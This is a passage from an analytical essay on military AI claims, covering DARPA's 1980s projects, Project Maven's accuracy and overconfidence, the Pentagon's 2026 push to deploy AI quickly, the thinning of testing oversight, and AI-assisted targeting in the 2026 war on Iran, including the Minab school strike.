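These demonstrations were genuine, but the engineers knew the course in advance and could tune the software to it. Each success was therefore weak evidence that the vehicle could drive on other roads.

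The second project, the pilot's associate, was supposed to act as a "virtual crew member" in a fighter cockpit. In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated it in a simulator, where it dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission and advised the pilot on evasive action. It took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing. The planners expected faster computers to close that gap, and computers did improve about as quickly as the planners had forecast. The Air Force was pleased enough to aim for a version that could fly within three years.

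By 1991 the project had stalled for other reasons. The software could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where they would leave the aircraft. Two Air Force managers wrote that year that the programme "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design". DARPA had forecast computing speed well because engineers could measure it and extrapolate from years of past figures. It had no comparable record of how quickly programs were improving at interpreting air combat.

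The battle-management project, which was meant to help naval staffs track ships and plan operations, did best. In 1986 DARPA and the Navy set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's operational headquarters at Pearl Harbor. The room received the same data as the headquarters but was isolated so that mistakes could not affect real operations. Experienced officers used the software and told the developers what was wrong with it. By 1987 it had cut some tasks from fifteen hours to as little as 90 minutes, and the first part had gone into regular use. A Pentagon insider who had told the Washington Post in 1984 that programmes like this were "duds" was wrong about this one.

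The time saved is good evidence for a device claim, but it does not show that the fleet made better decisions, and no enemy was trying to mislead the software. The project also had easier conditions than the other two. Its customer was eager, its speech recognition was used in a quiet office instead of a noisy cockpit, and officers already did the task by hand, so they could recognise a bad answer.

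### What the failure did to later research

Ciocca and colleagues write that the Pentagon considered the initiative a bad failure, and that it led to a long "AI winter" in which funders, including the armed forces, avoided large investments and abandoned promising research. The Good Science Project gives a more favourable account, arguing that even the land vehicle advanced computer vision. Both accounts can be true, since a programme can advance a field without keeping the promises that persuaded Congress to fund it. The winter also had other causes. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and many companies found their rule-based programs expensive to maintain.

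From 1986 DARPA also paid Carnegie Mellon for a more modest self-driving research vehicle, the NavLab, which could run slowly while its builders looked for accurate methods. Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student there, published a neural-network driving system in 1988, the year the larger project ended. In 1995 a later NavLab travelled from Washington to San Diego, steering itself for 98 per cent of the way. Kelly's schedule had been badly wrong, but a disappointed funder would have been mistaken to conclude from it that vehicles could not learn to drive.

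### Did DART repay thirty years of research?

The usual counterexample to the story of failure is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), a program for planning military transport. DARPA and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory rushed it into service after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and planners used it to schedule the movement of forces to the Gulf. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* reports that DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time and produced plans in hours that would otherwise have taken weeks. The book also repeats DARPA's statement that DART more than paid back the agency's thirty-year investment in AI.

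The first claim is plausible, because scheduling is a task at which computers clearly beat people. The second is much harder to check. It comes from the agency that had spent the money, and it depends on what the deployment would have cost without DART, which nobody could observe. The scale is also surprising. If the thirty-year investment came to only $1 billion, roughly the planned budget of Strategic Computing alone, then DART would have had to save:

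$1 billion / $61 billion ≈ 1.6 per cent

of the cost of the entire war. Transport was a large expense, so this is not impossible, but it is a lot to credit to a prototype. Some of the gain probably also came from ordinary improvements, such as a better database and a clearer display, that owed little to AI research.

If the claim were true, it would be a good argument for funding many small research projects, since one success can pay for a great many failures. It would not help much in predicting whether any particular project will succeed, and DARPA could not have picked out DART thirty years earlier.

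### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to have software search drone video, because it was collecting more than its analysts could watch. Google, an early contractor, left after its employees protested in 2018, and other companies, including Palantir, took over and extended the work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, describes Maven as a system that automatically detects and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Maven is now central to American targeting, including AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war on Iran.

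Military Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility its rate fell below 30 per cent. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of conditions in the test. If a quarter of the images came from bad conditions and Maven got 30 per cent of those right, it must have got 70 per cent of the others right:

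0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 70 = 60

Commanders need the score for the conditions they face, which is 30 in a snowstorm and 70 in clear desert. The comparison with human analysts is also incomplete without their score in bad weather.

Maven can be useful even when it is less accurate than an analyst. If analysts have time to watch only a tenth of the video, they will correctly identify at most about 8 of every 100 objects in it, while software that processes all of it will correctly identify about 60. But the software will also mislabel many of the rest, so its users need to know which identifications to check. The obvious guide is the confidence score that such software usually attaches to each one.

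### Right 25 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent confident

An Air Force test shows how badly that guide can fail. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One report from December 2021, gives an account of the test by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The test was of an experimental program for recognising missiles, which may have had no connection with Maven.

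The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, and performed well. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", in Simpson's words, while it remained 90 per cent confident that it was right. By the measure used earlier for human forecasters, its overconfidence was:

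90 − 25 = 65 percentage points

That is about twice the 33-point gap among the NATO officials who thought they had a 90 per cent chance of being right.

Simpson blamed the training data. A recognition program learns which pixel patterns went with which labels in its training data, and its confidence score reflects how strongly a new image matches those patterns. Engineers can test the scores on images whose contents they know, and adjust them until a score of 90 per cent means that nine in ten answers are right. That adjustment holds only for images like the ones they used. A missile seen from above may strongly match the pattern for something else, and the program has no separate way to detect that its training data included no such view.

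This makes the usual safeguard unreliable. Suppose an analyst must double-check every identification scored below 80 per cent. If the scores stay near 90, the analyst will check almost none of them, and about 75 of every 100 identifications will be wrong and still go through.

The evidence is thin because it comes only from one general's remarks, which did not include the number of images or the accuracy under the original conditions. Military Times has since described the 25 per cent figure as a result "in real conditions". This is an overstatement, because the testers had changed the sensor and the angle but had not used the program in combat. Simpson did not think the Air Force should give up on such software, and more varied training data might well have fixed this fault. However, the Pentagon has fewer pictures of Chinese and Russian missiles than carmakers have of pedestrians, and an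 enemy can deliberately create unfamiliar conditions.

### Better results, and what they measured

Military AI has also produced impressive results. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in which an AI system drew up plans for a complex operation in under a minute. Evaluators rated 97 per cent of its plans viable, compared with 48 per cent of those by human planners, who took about 19 minutes.

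Richards and Arrington note that the company behind the software had cleaned and reformatted the data beforehand, and that the whole trial lasted two weeks. A plan counted as "viable" if it fitted constraints such as fuel and the available aircraft, which is a lower standard than beating an opponent. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. Even so, a twentyfold gain in speed with fewer basic errors is a real achievement, and language models have improved a good deal since.

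Officers reported weaker results from Air Force testing in the same year. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force gave the example of a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target under cloud, according to TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Pilots had run into the same problem in the 1991 Gulf War. Claude expected later versions to take the weather into account, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes him as saying that a person would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future".

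Predictive maintenance is better suited to AI. Software uses sensor readings and repair records to estimate when an aircraft part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it beforehand. Parts fail often, mechanics record what they find, and no adversary is trying to deceive the software, so developers get frequent and accurate feedback. The services have reported fewer unplanned repairs on some aircraft. But GAO found in December 2022 that they had made limited progress in adopting the method in the twenty years since the Pentagon first told them to, and that they did not consistently measure its results.

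### The 2026 strategy

On 9 January the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has called itself since September 2025, issued a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department's AI office to get the newest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of their public release. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Its targets include rules on data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification".

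The strategy names seven "pace-setting projects". They include a competition to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI, software agents that help plan campaigns and strikes, and a project to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each project's first demonstration to real users was due within six months, by 9 July.

Two smaller provisions may matter as much as the projects. Hegseth told budget officials to review the funding of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI. That gives planners a reason to include AI, but no equal reason to report that it failed. He also ordered the AI office to measure usage and "mission impact", and said that future funding should depend mainly on these measures. Impact is the right thing to measure, but usage is far easier to count, and soldiers may use a tool heavily because it is good or because their commander told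 them to.

Two commentators, Kane and Chaudhry (2026), report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department missed the July deadline and has not said how the projects stand. But Richards and Arrington write that one of the seven, Agent Network, launched in June. It scans intelligence and other military systems and offers commanders options within seconds, while people choose the targets. A launch is not quite the demonstration that Hegseth ordered, but this project had at least produced something. Missing a six-month deadline is also minor in a field where programmes have run years late. The department's silence matters more, because the demonstrations were supposed to provide the evidence that the faster approach worked.

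On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. It calls for the most advanced models to reach national-security staff "without delay" and requires AI to be reliable and controllable. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that it drops the several layers of review before deployment that its predecessor required. The Council on Foreign Relations reads it more favourably, as requiring both speed and safeguards.

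Kane and Chaudhry criticise the memorandum for requiring deployment within a month and for naming no office to ensure that the models are safe. The first criticism is wrong, because the 30-day rule appears only in Hegseth's January strategy. The second is partly right. Trump gave the defence secretary, working through the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. But he provided no money for this work, and he made a proposed AI test range conditional on funding from Congress.

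Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' drone efforts together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on the guidance that followed exactly two months later. The command is meant to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A single command could settle disputes between the services over drones. It would also have a strong interest in showing that drones work, much as Joint Forces Command had a strong interest in showing that its concepts worked.

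### Networked command and Replicator

Two slightly older programmes show how hard it is to learn whether such promises have come true. The first is a network meant to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. The Pentagon announced a "minimum viable" version in February 2024. Fourteen months later, GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) reported that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its investments in the network or track its progress. The services were building their own systems largely in isolation, and units knew little about what others had learned from experiments. The Pentagon had asked for more than $1.4 billion for the network that year.

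The original aim was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely regarded this as unrealistic and unhelpful. The Pentagon had quietly dropped its boldest promise, as it had with network-centric warfare, but it had not set a measurable goal in its place, so nobody could say how far the network had succeeded.

Replicator, by contrast, had a numerical target and a deadline. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced in August 2023 that it would field several thousand cheap autonomous drones and other uncrewed craft within two years. In June 2025 Hegseth told Congress that the programme had made "enormous strides" towards that goal. That August its former director, T. S. Allen, declared "mission accomplished" (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*).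 However, the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites one former defence official who said the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by the deadline.

These statements may all describe the same drones. MeriTalk reported that the programme had delivered hundreds and put thousands more on contract. The programme looks successful if drones on contract count, but well short of its goal if only those in soldiers' hands do, much as the F-117's success rate depended on which missions counted as attempts. Counting only the drones in soldiers' hands is fairer, because the promise was to field them, but there is little evidence for that count. Responsible Statecraft presents "hundreds" as a finding of the Congressional Research Service, when the service was passing on one person's account, and DefenseScoop (2025) found the Pentagon "tight-lipped" about what it had delivered.

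Hundreds of drones in two years is still quick by the Pentagon's standards, and its current programme is larger. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the department plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the companies that did best in its second competitive trial. Testing suppliers' drones before placing the main order is better than relying on the suppliers' own claims. However, buying the drones is only part of the task. In June 2026 GAO warned that confusion over who was responsible for the Navy's autonomous craft put the fleet's urgent needs at risk.

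### Who tests military AI

In an operational test, ordinary users try out a system under realistic conditions, including an opponent who resists. Congress created an office to oversee these tests in 1983, the year Strategic Computing began, because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. The office's director reports to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense, and a major weapon cannot go into full production until the director has reported on its tests.

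In May 2025 Hegseth ordered this office to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 and to stop using contractors, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office keeps its legal powers, which he could not remove and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive, but it now has about half as many people to use them. The rule about full production also fits AI poorly, because a new language model usually arrives as a software update and never goes into production.

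Much of the work of checking AI therefore falls to the Pentagon's own AI office. Its Responsible AI division is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the division had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. By then, according to GAO, the department had 378 uses of AI to keep track of.

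GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, four said their requirements did not follow the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after its release. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage and may not have settled these questions yet.

The AI office has also lost some independence. Until August 2025 it reported to the deputy secretary. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board, so the same official is responsible for removing obstacles to AI and for the staff whose findings could slow its adoption. According to Air University, Hegseth said that the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks", which may discourage testers from asking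 for more time.

GAO's auditors remain independent, but they examine records and interview officials rather than run trials themselves. In December 2025 they made 13 recommendations for improving the Pentagon's testing policies (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025). They aimed partly to get weapons to troops sooner, so they did not see testing as only a source of delay.

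### Why one certificate is not enough

The Pentagon traditionally tests a system once, certifies it and uses it for years. This works for bombs because each one is almost identical to the one that passed the test. Kane and Chaudhry argue that this approach fails for language models, which do many tasks and change constantly. A new version may be better on average but worse at one task that matters to a particular unit. Parnas's objection to trusting large untested programs applies again with each new version.

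Some arithmetic shows the size of the problem. Suppose testers want to be 95 per cent sure that a dangerous error occurs less than once in 1,000 uses. If the trials are independent, they need about 3,000 in a row without such an error, because:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

This is a modest amount of testing for a model that stays in service for ten years, but if a new version arrives every month, testers have to run 100 trials a day to keep the same assurance. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. If each company releases four models a year, a new model will arrive about every eleven days.

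Computers can run many of these trials automatically, and 3,000 written questions may take only minutes. But an automatic test mainly catches errors that people have thought to look for, and it doesn't include tired operators or an inventive enemy. The newer systems' answers are also harder to check. A former official told Good Morning America that in about 2019 military software could count 20 people in a photograph. A current model can add that none of them were there the day before, note the weapons beside them, and almost write the first draft of the intelligence report. Anyone can check a count of 20, but a report contains dozens of statements and inferences, and a single error among them may be important.

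Freezing the model would not solve the problem. The missile-recognition program failed because its sensor changed while the software stayed the same, and the Excalibur shell failed in Ukraine because the enemy adapted. A frozen model also keeps faults that its maker has since corrected. Users need repeated testing and a record of errors in service. Three of GAO's ten officials could not promise this monitoring.

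### The case that delay is more dangerous

Hegseth replies that the United States is in a race. In the January strategy he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that AI will not behave as its users intend. Commercial models improve so quickly that a military that takes two years to approve one will always be using obsolete software. Its enemies may not wait, and people find many faults only by using a system.

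Militaries can also be too slow to adopt new technology. American airmen took almost twenty years to embrace laser-guided bombs that had already proved effective in Vietnam. Kane and Chaudhry want more testing, but agree that many of the barriers the Pentagon has removed were long overdue for removal. Ciocca and colleagues warn against exaggerated promises, but are just as worried that the United States will fall behind its rivals if it is unwilling to tolerate failure.

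But whether delay costs more than error depends on the use. Let a month's delay cost 1 unit of lost benefit, and let a month's testing have a 5 per cent chance of catching a serious flaw. If the software helps to choose targets and the flaw would cost 100 units, the month is well spent:

0.05 × 100 = 5

If the software drafts travel orders and the flaw would cause 4 units of harm, the testing is worth only 0.2 units and the department should not wait. These figures are invented, but the 30-day rule covers both kinds of software, and no single deadline can be right for both.

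Speed and testing also conflict less than the strategy implies. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators come to distrust and stop using a model whose faults nobody has identified, so hasty deployment can slow real adoption. The Navy's test room at Pearl Harbor got software into regular use within about a year by letting officers find its errors first. The "continuous field experimentation" Hegseth calls for, with operator feedback within days, could produce the same kind of evidence if the department records failures as carefully as deployment speed.

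## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, lasted 38 days and was the largest combat test so far of the Pentagon's claims about AI-assisted targeting. The software helped American forces strike thousands of targets quickly, as its supporters had promised. But an American missile destroyed a school on the first day, and the two sides were still fighting in late November.

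### How Maven produced and ranked targets

The campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, the current form of Project Maven. Palantir makes the system, and the American version includes Anthropic's language model Claude. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined enemy positions from radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that during the planning Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The AI tools also evaluated strikes afterwards.

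Satellite images alone would overwhelm human analysts. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an executive at the satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of imagery.

Maven could draw on existing target lists. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, and each entry has a particular agency responsible for keeping it up to date. American planners had been preparing for a war with Iran for decades and added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before it began. The published totals do not separate targets that Maven found from those it took from older lists and ranked.

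People still had to approve the strikes. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that legal advisers review each nominated target and that a three-star commander usually approves it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which ran the campaign, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said AI had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds.

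Kane and Chaudhry put the first 24 hours at roughly 1,000 targets, more than double the opening pace of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Breaking Defense quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying the total was 13,000 targets in 38 days. According to Tech Brew, identifying targets took 2,000 analysts in 2003 and apparently only about 20 people in the war on Iran. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that by September, Stanley said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The device claim, that the software can produce and rank targets much faster than people can, therefore has good support.

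### What the strikes achieved

The Pentagon's fullest public account is the *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services* of 19 May (Cooper, 2026). Cooper reported more than 13,500 strikes, which he said had damaged or destroyed over 85 per cent of the industry that made Iran's missiles, drones and naval weapons, and 82 per cent of its air-defence missile systems. He said the strikes had also destroyed 161 vessels and that Iran's air force had stopped flying. Thirteen American service members died. Outsiders can check some of this fairly easily, since sunken warships and empty runways show up in satellite images.

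Missiles are harder to count. According to PBS, President Trump said in late March that the strikes had knocked out 90 per cent of Iran's missiles and launchers, but by mid-May he said that 82 per cent of the missiles were gone. Medill, a news service at Northwestern University's journalism school, reports that a senator asked Cooper about a confidential CIA assessment that Iran still had more than three quarters of its mobile launchers and missiles. Cooper replied that the published numbers were "not accurate".

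The two estimates put the share of missiles that survived at about a fifth and at more than three quarters. Some of this gap may come from different definitions, as it did with earlier damage counts. Cooper said the strikes "destroyed or buried" much of the missile force, and a missile in a blocked tunnel is out of action only until someone digs it out. Without an independent count, outsiders can't tell which estimate is closer.

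### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

News organisations have reported the Iranian state media's death toll as either 168 people in total or 168 children and 14 adults. Independent investigators counted fewer deaths. Amnesty International counted 156, including more than 120 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). These two counts are the best available, though neither is an official final toll.

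The missile itself appears to have worked. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the UN mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

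The school building had once been part of the base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence was built to separate them, and the school got its own public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. Yet The New York Times (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the military's preliminary findings, that the Defense Intelligence Agency coding Central Command received still labelled the building a military target. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July that, according to public reporting, an analyst had questioned the label as early as 2019.

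In July, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reported for CNN that the military's databases also contained later warnings that information about possible targets was badly out of date. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Citing CNN's reporting, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the target database.

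These accounts come mostly from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April. A US official told CNN that it had been delayed since then because investigators needed to examine failures going back years. Kaine asked for answers by 14 August. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

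As of early July, the military had also not ordered the third and final stage of its standard battle damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence and judge how the strike affected the wider mission. Analysts had finished the first two stages within a week, which was enough to show that the United States was responsible. One official said that the independent investigation had replaced the third stage, but one of CNN's sources said that both could have gone ahead at the same time.

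CNN's source also suggested a motive, saying that senior leaders did not want a repeat of 2025. That year, a third-stage assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's director later lost his job. If the source is right, senior leaders were discouraging the kind of assessment that could show whether AI-assisted targeting was working.

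### What is known about AI's part

According to Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, investigators examined whether Maven or other AI tools had contributed to the mistake. The Pentagon has not published their conclusions. The leaked findings concern old data and the people who failed to correct it.

Arquilla (2026), a long-time defence analyst, calls the strike "a terrible man-machine failure" in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*. He argues that the AI used old data and that nobody took the time to check it against recent satellite images. O'Connor writes that media reports partly blame over-reliance on AI for the strike. These explanations may be right, but the leaked findings do not establish them. A former senior official warned the Washington Post against assuming that Maven was involved, and said he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

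The same kind of mistake has happened without AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because the military's databases did not show that the embassy had moved. If Maven simply took the school's label from the database, an older planning system could have passed on the same error.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, does not fit the CNN account very well, because in that account the databases contained warnings and people chose to bypass them. But the public evidence does not rule out the possibility that commanders were also too confident in targets that Maven had ranked highly.

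AI could also have contributed indirectly. If software lets a headquarters prepare 1,000 targets for the first day instead of 400, analysts have 600 more entries to recheck before the war starts. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told the Washington Post that supplying accurate, current data was the biggest challenge. An indirect effect of this kind is plausible, but testing for it would require knowing how many entries were overdue for checking and how many the planners would have used without Maven.

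### Does each target get under three minutes?

Arquilla's main argument is about haste. American and Israeli forces hit about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, by his estimate, so he divides the minutes in a day by 500:

(24 × 60) / 500 = 2.88 minutes

Arquilla calls this a terrible rush for the person who has to approve each strike. The American figures alone come close to his estimate early on, but the pace then slowed. Cooper's running totals, which the Washington Post reported on 11 March and Israel National News two weeks later, give these approximate rates when combined with the first-day and final figures:

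| Period | Targets struck | Average per day | Minutes each, if reviewed one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| Next 11 days | 4,500 | 409 | 3.5 |
| Next 14 days | 4,500 | 321 | 4.5 |
| Last 12 days | 3,000 | 250 | 5.8 |

The last column is meaningful only if a single person or team reviews every target in turn. With several teams working at once, the time available is:

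minutes per target = teams on duty × 1,440 / targets per day

Twenty teams working for 24 hours would have about 58 minutes for each of 500 targets. A force can also review fixed targets, such as factories and bases, long before it strikes them. The Israeli military said the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying targets before the war, but 5,000 hours spread over 5,000 targets would average only one hour each.

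The calculation may still apply to the last step. If one commander approves each target separately, he has less than three minutes for each, because the calculation leaves no time for sleep. If he approves long lists, he can spend longer on each list, but he relies on other people to have checked the entries.

The reported cut in staff is a better reason for concern. If half of the 20 people reported by Tech Brew were on duty at any time and faced 500 targets a day, they would have about 29 minutes of one person's time for each target. With the same number of targets, half of the 2,000 analysts of 2003 would have had 48 hours for each. The comparison is rough, because the 20 people were identifying targets and others did the legal review. It also counts only human work, and software may do much of that work well, but people still need time to notice what the software missed.

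The military had had about ten years to correct the Minab entry, so a lack of time on 28 February does not explain the error. It could also have rechecked the first day's target list. If each of 1,000 targets took two hours (an illustrative figure), 50 analysts working ten hours a day could have finished in four days. CNN's sources said the commanders were in a hurry, but the United States had chosen when to start the war.

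More time would help most with judgements that have no fixed rule. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British practice a legal adviser considers whether the force can lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike may still turn an ally or a local population against the attacker. Before governments build AI further into targeting, Summers wants them to decide which of these judgements must stay with people.

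### The war after the 38 days

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son succeeded him and the government carried on. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum allowing 60 days for negotiations. It broke down in July, after Iran attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz. By 10 July American forces had hit more than 170 further targets, according to The Week's *Strait of Hormuz standoff* (2026). The next day, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (Holland and Alashray, 2026) reported that Trump had declared the ceasefire finished, though talks would continue.

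Two weeks later Cooper advised stopping the new strikes. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reports that he told the Pentagon and the White House that the designated targets "had been mostly exhausted". Cooper was talking about the two-week campaign around the strait, though O'Connor and others have taken him to mean that the United States had run out of targets in Iran. He also said that American forces had never struck 20 per cent of the targets designated for Epic Fury. If the 13,000 they did strike were the other 80 per cent, the full list had about 16,250 targets, of which about 3,250 remained.

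So the military still had targets, but Cooper saw no point in continuing the limited campaign. Trump paused the strikes on 24 July, but O'Connor reported that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to use the strait.

### The dispute over what the war showed

Cooper told Congress in May that "in 38 days, we rolled back 40 years of Iranian military investment". He judged the campaign by the narrow mission of wrecking Iran's missile, drone and naval forces. By that standard it achieved a great deal, even if the CIA's figures on missiles are right.

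He also made the larger claim that Iran had only a "nuisance capability" left and could no longer threaten major operations in the region. The first part may have been accurate, but such a capability can be enough to close a strait. A shipowner will keep a tanker in port if there is even a small chance of losing it, so Iran did not need a navy to stop most of the traffic.

Arquilla concludes that strategic air power has failed again, even with AI. If the aim was to make Iran's government give way, the evidence since July supports him. The war also severely tested Colonel Warden's 1990s theory that attacks on an enemy's leadership cause paralysis. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, and American forces made more than 2,000 strikes on command and control. Cooper reported "paralysis, and internal confusion", but Iran's leaders still negotiated an agreement and then fought for the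 strait. However, bombing alone has often failed to make governments surrender, so another failure is weak evidence about AI.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, made a more specific criticism, telling O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The targeting systems generate as many valuable military targets as possible, but they weren't designed to assess whether hitting those targets would win the war. Defense One (2026) had reported a similar criticism in March, that no "causal mechanism" connected the targets with the war's aims. Feldstein's criticism concerns the gap between a system claim and an outcome claim, so it can hold even if the software worked. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely done what it was built to do.

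Larry Lewis, who founded the AI centre at the Center for Naval Analyses, is most worried about the lack of checking after a strike. He told O'Connor that a military that does not assess its AI-assisted operations cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse. At Minab, two stages of assessment quickly exposed the mistake. Lewis's criticism fits what happened after the first week, when the third stage did not follow and, according to CNN's sources, Central Command "locked down" interviews that could have helped other commanders avoid similar errors. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for AI features that would help prevent civilian harm, so companies rarely build them.

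### Conclusions the war cannot support

There was no comparable campaign without AI, so nobody can measure how much difference Maven made. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a poor comparison because it included a large ground war, and the aircraft, weapons and target lists were different. American forces might have hit nearly as many targets in Iran with older software and more analysts.

Some evidence suggests that factors other than the speed of targeting limited the pace. Project Maven has raised targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day, according to a book cited by Kane and Chaudhry. American forces struck an average of 342 a day, about a fifteenth of that. If the higher figure is realistic, aircraft, crews and munitions must have limited the pace for most of the campaign, and producing targets faster would have added little. Stanley himself said that the war had exposed the need for a better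 way to plan operations around the stock of munitions expected over 90 days. In July the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned privately that the force was also short of air-defence interceptors.

We also can't tell from the war whether AI made civilian deaths more or less likely. According to Arquilla, American and Israeli air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals in the following weeks. To get an error rate, investigators would need to know which of these strikes were mistakes, which country carried out each one, and how many other mistakes have gone unreported. They would then need the same figures for a similar campaign without AI.

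Even a lower error rate could go with more deaths. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an older method makes 2 serious mistakes per 1,000 strikes and a newer one makes 1, but that the newer method raises the pace from 100 strikes a day to 500:

100 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.2 mistakes a day

500 × 1 / 1,000 = 0.5 mistakes a day

Supporters could truthfully say that the software had halved the error rate, though critics would also be right that mistakes had become two and a half times as frequent.

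The Pentagon could use its own records to compare targets that Maven had found with targets from the older lists, and entries that analysts had recently rechecked with those they had not. These would not be controlled experiments, because the groups would differ in other ways, but they would help show whether the mistakes came mainly from the software, old data or the decision to bypass the warnings.

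## Whether the military record is a sound guide to AI capability claims

Anyone who cites these military failures as a reason to doubt claims about AI is arguing by analogy. Written out, the argument is:

1. Promises that accurate weapons and better information would win wars quickly have mostly failed.
2. They failed largely because the institutions that made them had reasons to believe or exaggerate good news.
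3. The same pressures act on people who make claims about AI.
4. So listeners should discount claims about what AI will achieve.

The argument from military history is mainly about the people who make promises about technology, so the differences between a bombsight and a language model matter less than they seem to. The argument may still be weak if critics picked the failures in hindsight, if the failures had other causes, or if AI companies work under different pressures. Wirtz notes that the strategist Colin Gray, whose doubts about the revolution in military affairs have held up well, warned against dubious historical analogies, including his own.

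### Did critics pick the failures?

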